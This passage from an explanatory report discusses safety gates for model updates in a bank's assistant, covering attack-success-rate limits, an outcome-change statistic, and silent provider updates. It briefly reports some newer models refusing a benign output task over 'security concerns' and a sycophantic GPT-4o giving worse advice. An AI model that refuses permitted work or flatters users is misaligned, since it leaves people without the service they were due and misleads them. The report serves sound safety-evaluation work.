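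Their exploratory trial found the kind of problem a gate should catch. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data that a program might not expect. Three of the newer models returned empty JSON because of security concerns, while the older Haiku 3.5 produced the output. A gate that checks only format could reject a model for being more careful, so someone needs to read these failures too.

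The trial is weak evidence that the whole procedure works. Its 25 prompts included no jailbreaks, and no gate held back a real update. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set the limits by intuition and that nobody knows how many runs are enough. For example, if the bank sets an absolute limit of no unsafe responses to its fifty self-harm prompts, a model with a true ASR of 2% passes 36% of the time, while one with an ASR of 0.5% fails 22% of the time. The non-inferiority test described earlier would be a better basis for a gate, because it requires evidence that the update is acceptable.

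Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, offer a simple statistic for finding the requests that need review after an update. Let g(x) be the type of outcome that a system chooses for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the customer to a person. For versions t and t + 1,

D = probability that g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)

In practice, D is the share of test requests whose outcome changed. A high D doesn't mean the update is bad, since the new outcomes may be better. D also has to be compared with that of an unchanged system. If the bank treats "safe" and "unsafe" as the outcomes, 75 of its 700 requests changed outcome, so D is 10.7%. An unchanged system would have a D of about 5.7%, from about 20 chance flips in each direction.

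Abbas and colleagues point out that D doesn't register a change in what an answer contains if the type of outcome stays the same. The sycophantic GPT-4o still answered its users, so D could have been close to zero while the advice became much worse. They recommend scoring the content separately and testing each update on both a persistent set of requests and a fresh one. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments, so it gives no guidance on what value of D should worry a team.

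### Updates that no gate can stop

A gate works only when the deployer can refuse an update. When the bank moves from one pinned model to another, the old one keeps serving customers until the new one passes. But if the provider loosens a filter behind the same model name, the change applies to every request immediately, so the bank can't test it before customers use it. Chishti and colleagues present their framework as an answer to silent updates, but for those the gate can only raise an alarm and start a response.

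The harm then depends on how fast the bank detects the change and reacts. Suppose 40 people a day try to misuse the assistant and a silent change raises the ASR by five percentage points, which adds two harmful answers a day. Weekly scans of 700 prompts took 3.7 days on average to find such a rise. If the bank needs another day to confirm it and switch to a fallback, customers will have received about nine extra harmful answers. An instant switch would reduce this to about seven, and only faster detection could bring it much lower.

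The fallback might be a model from another provider or a reduced version of the assistant that answers only routine questions. It has to pass the gate before the bank needs it. If another company serves it, the bank also has to keep scanning it, because that company can change it without notice too.
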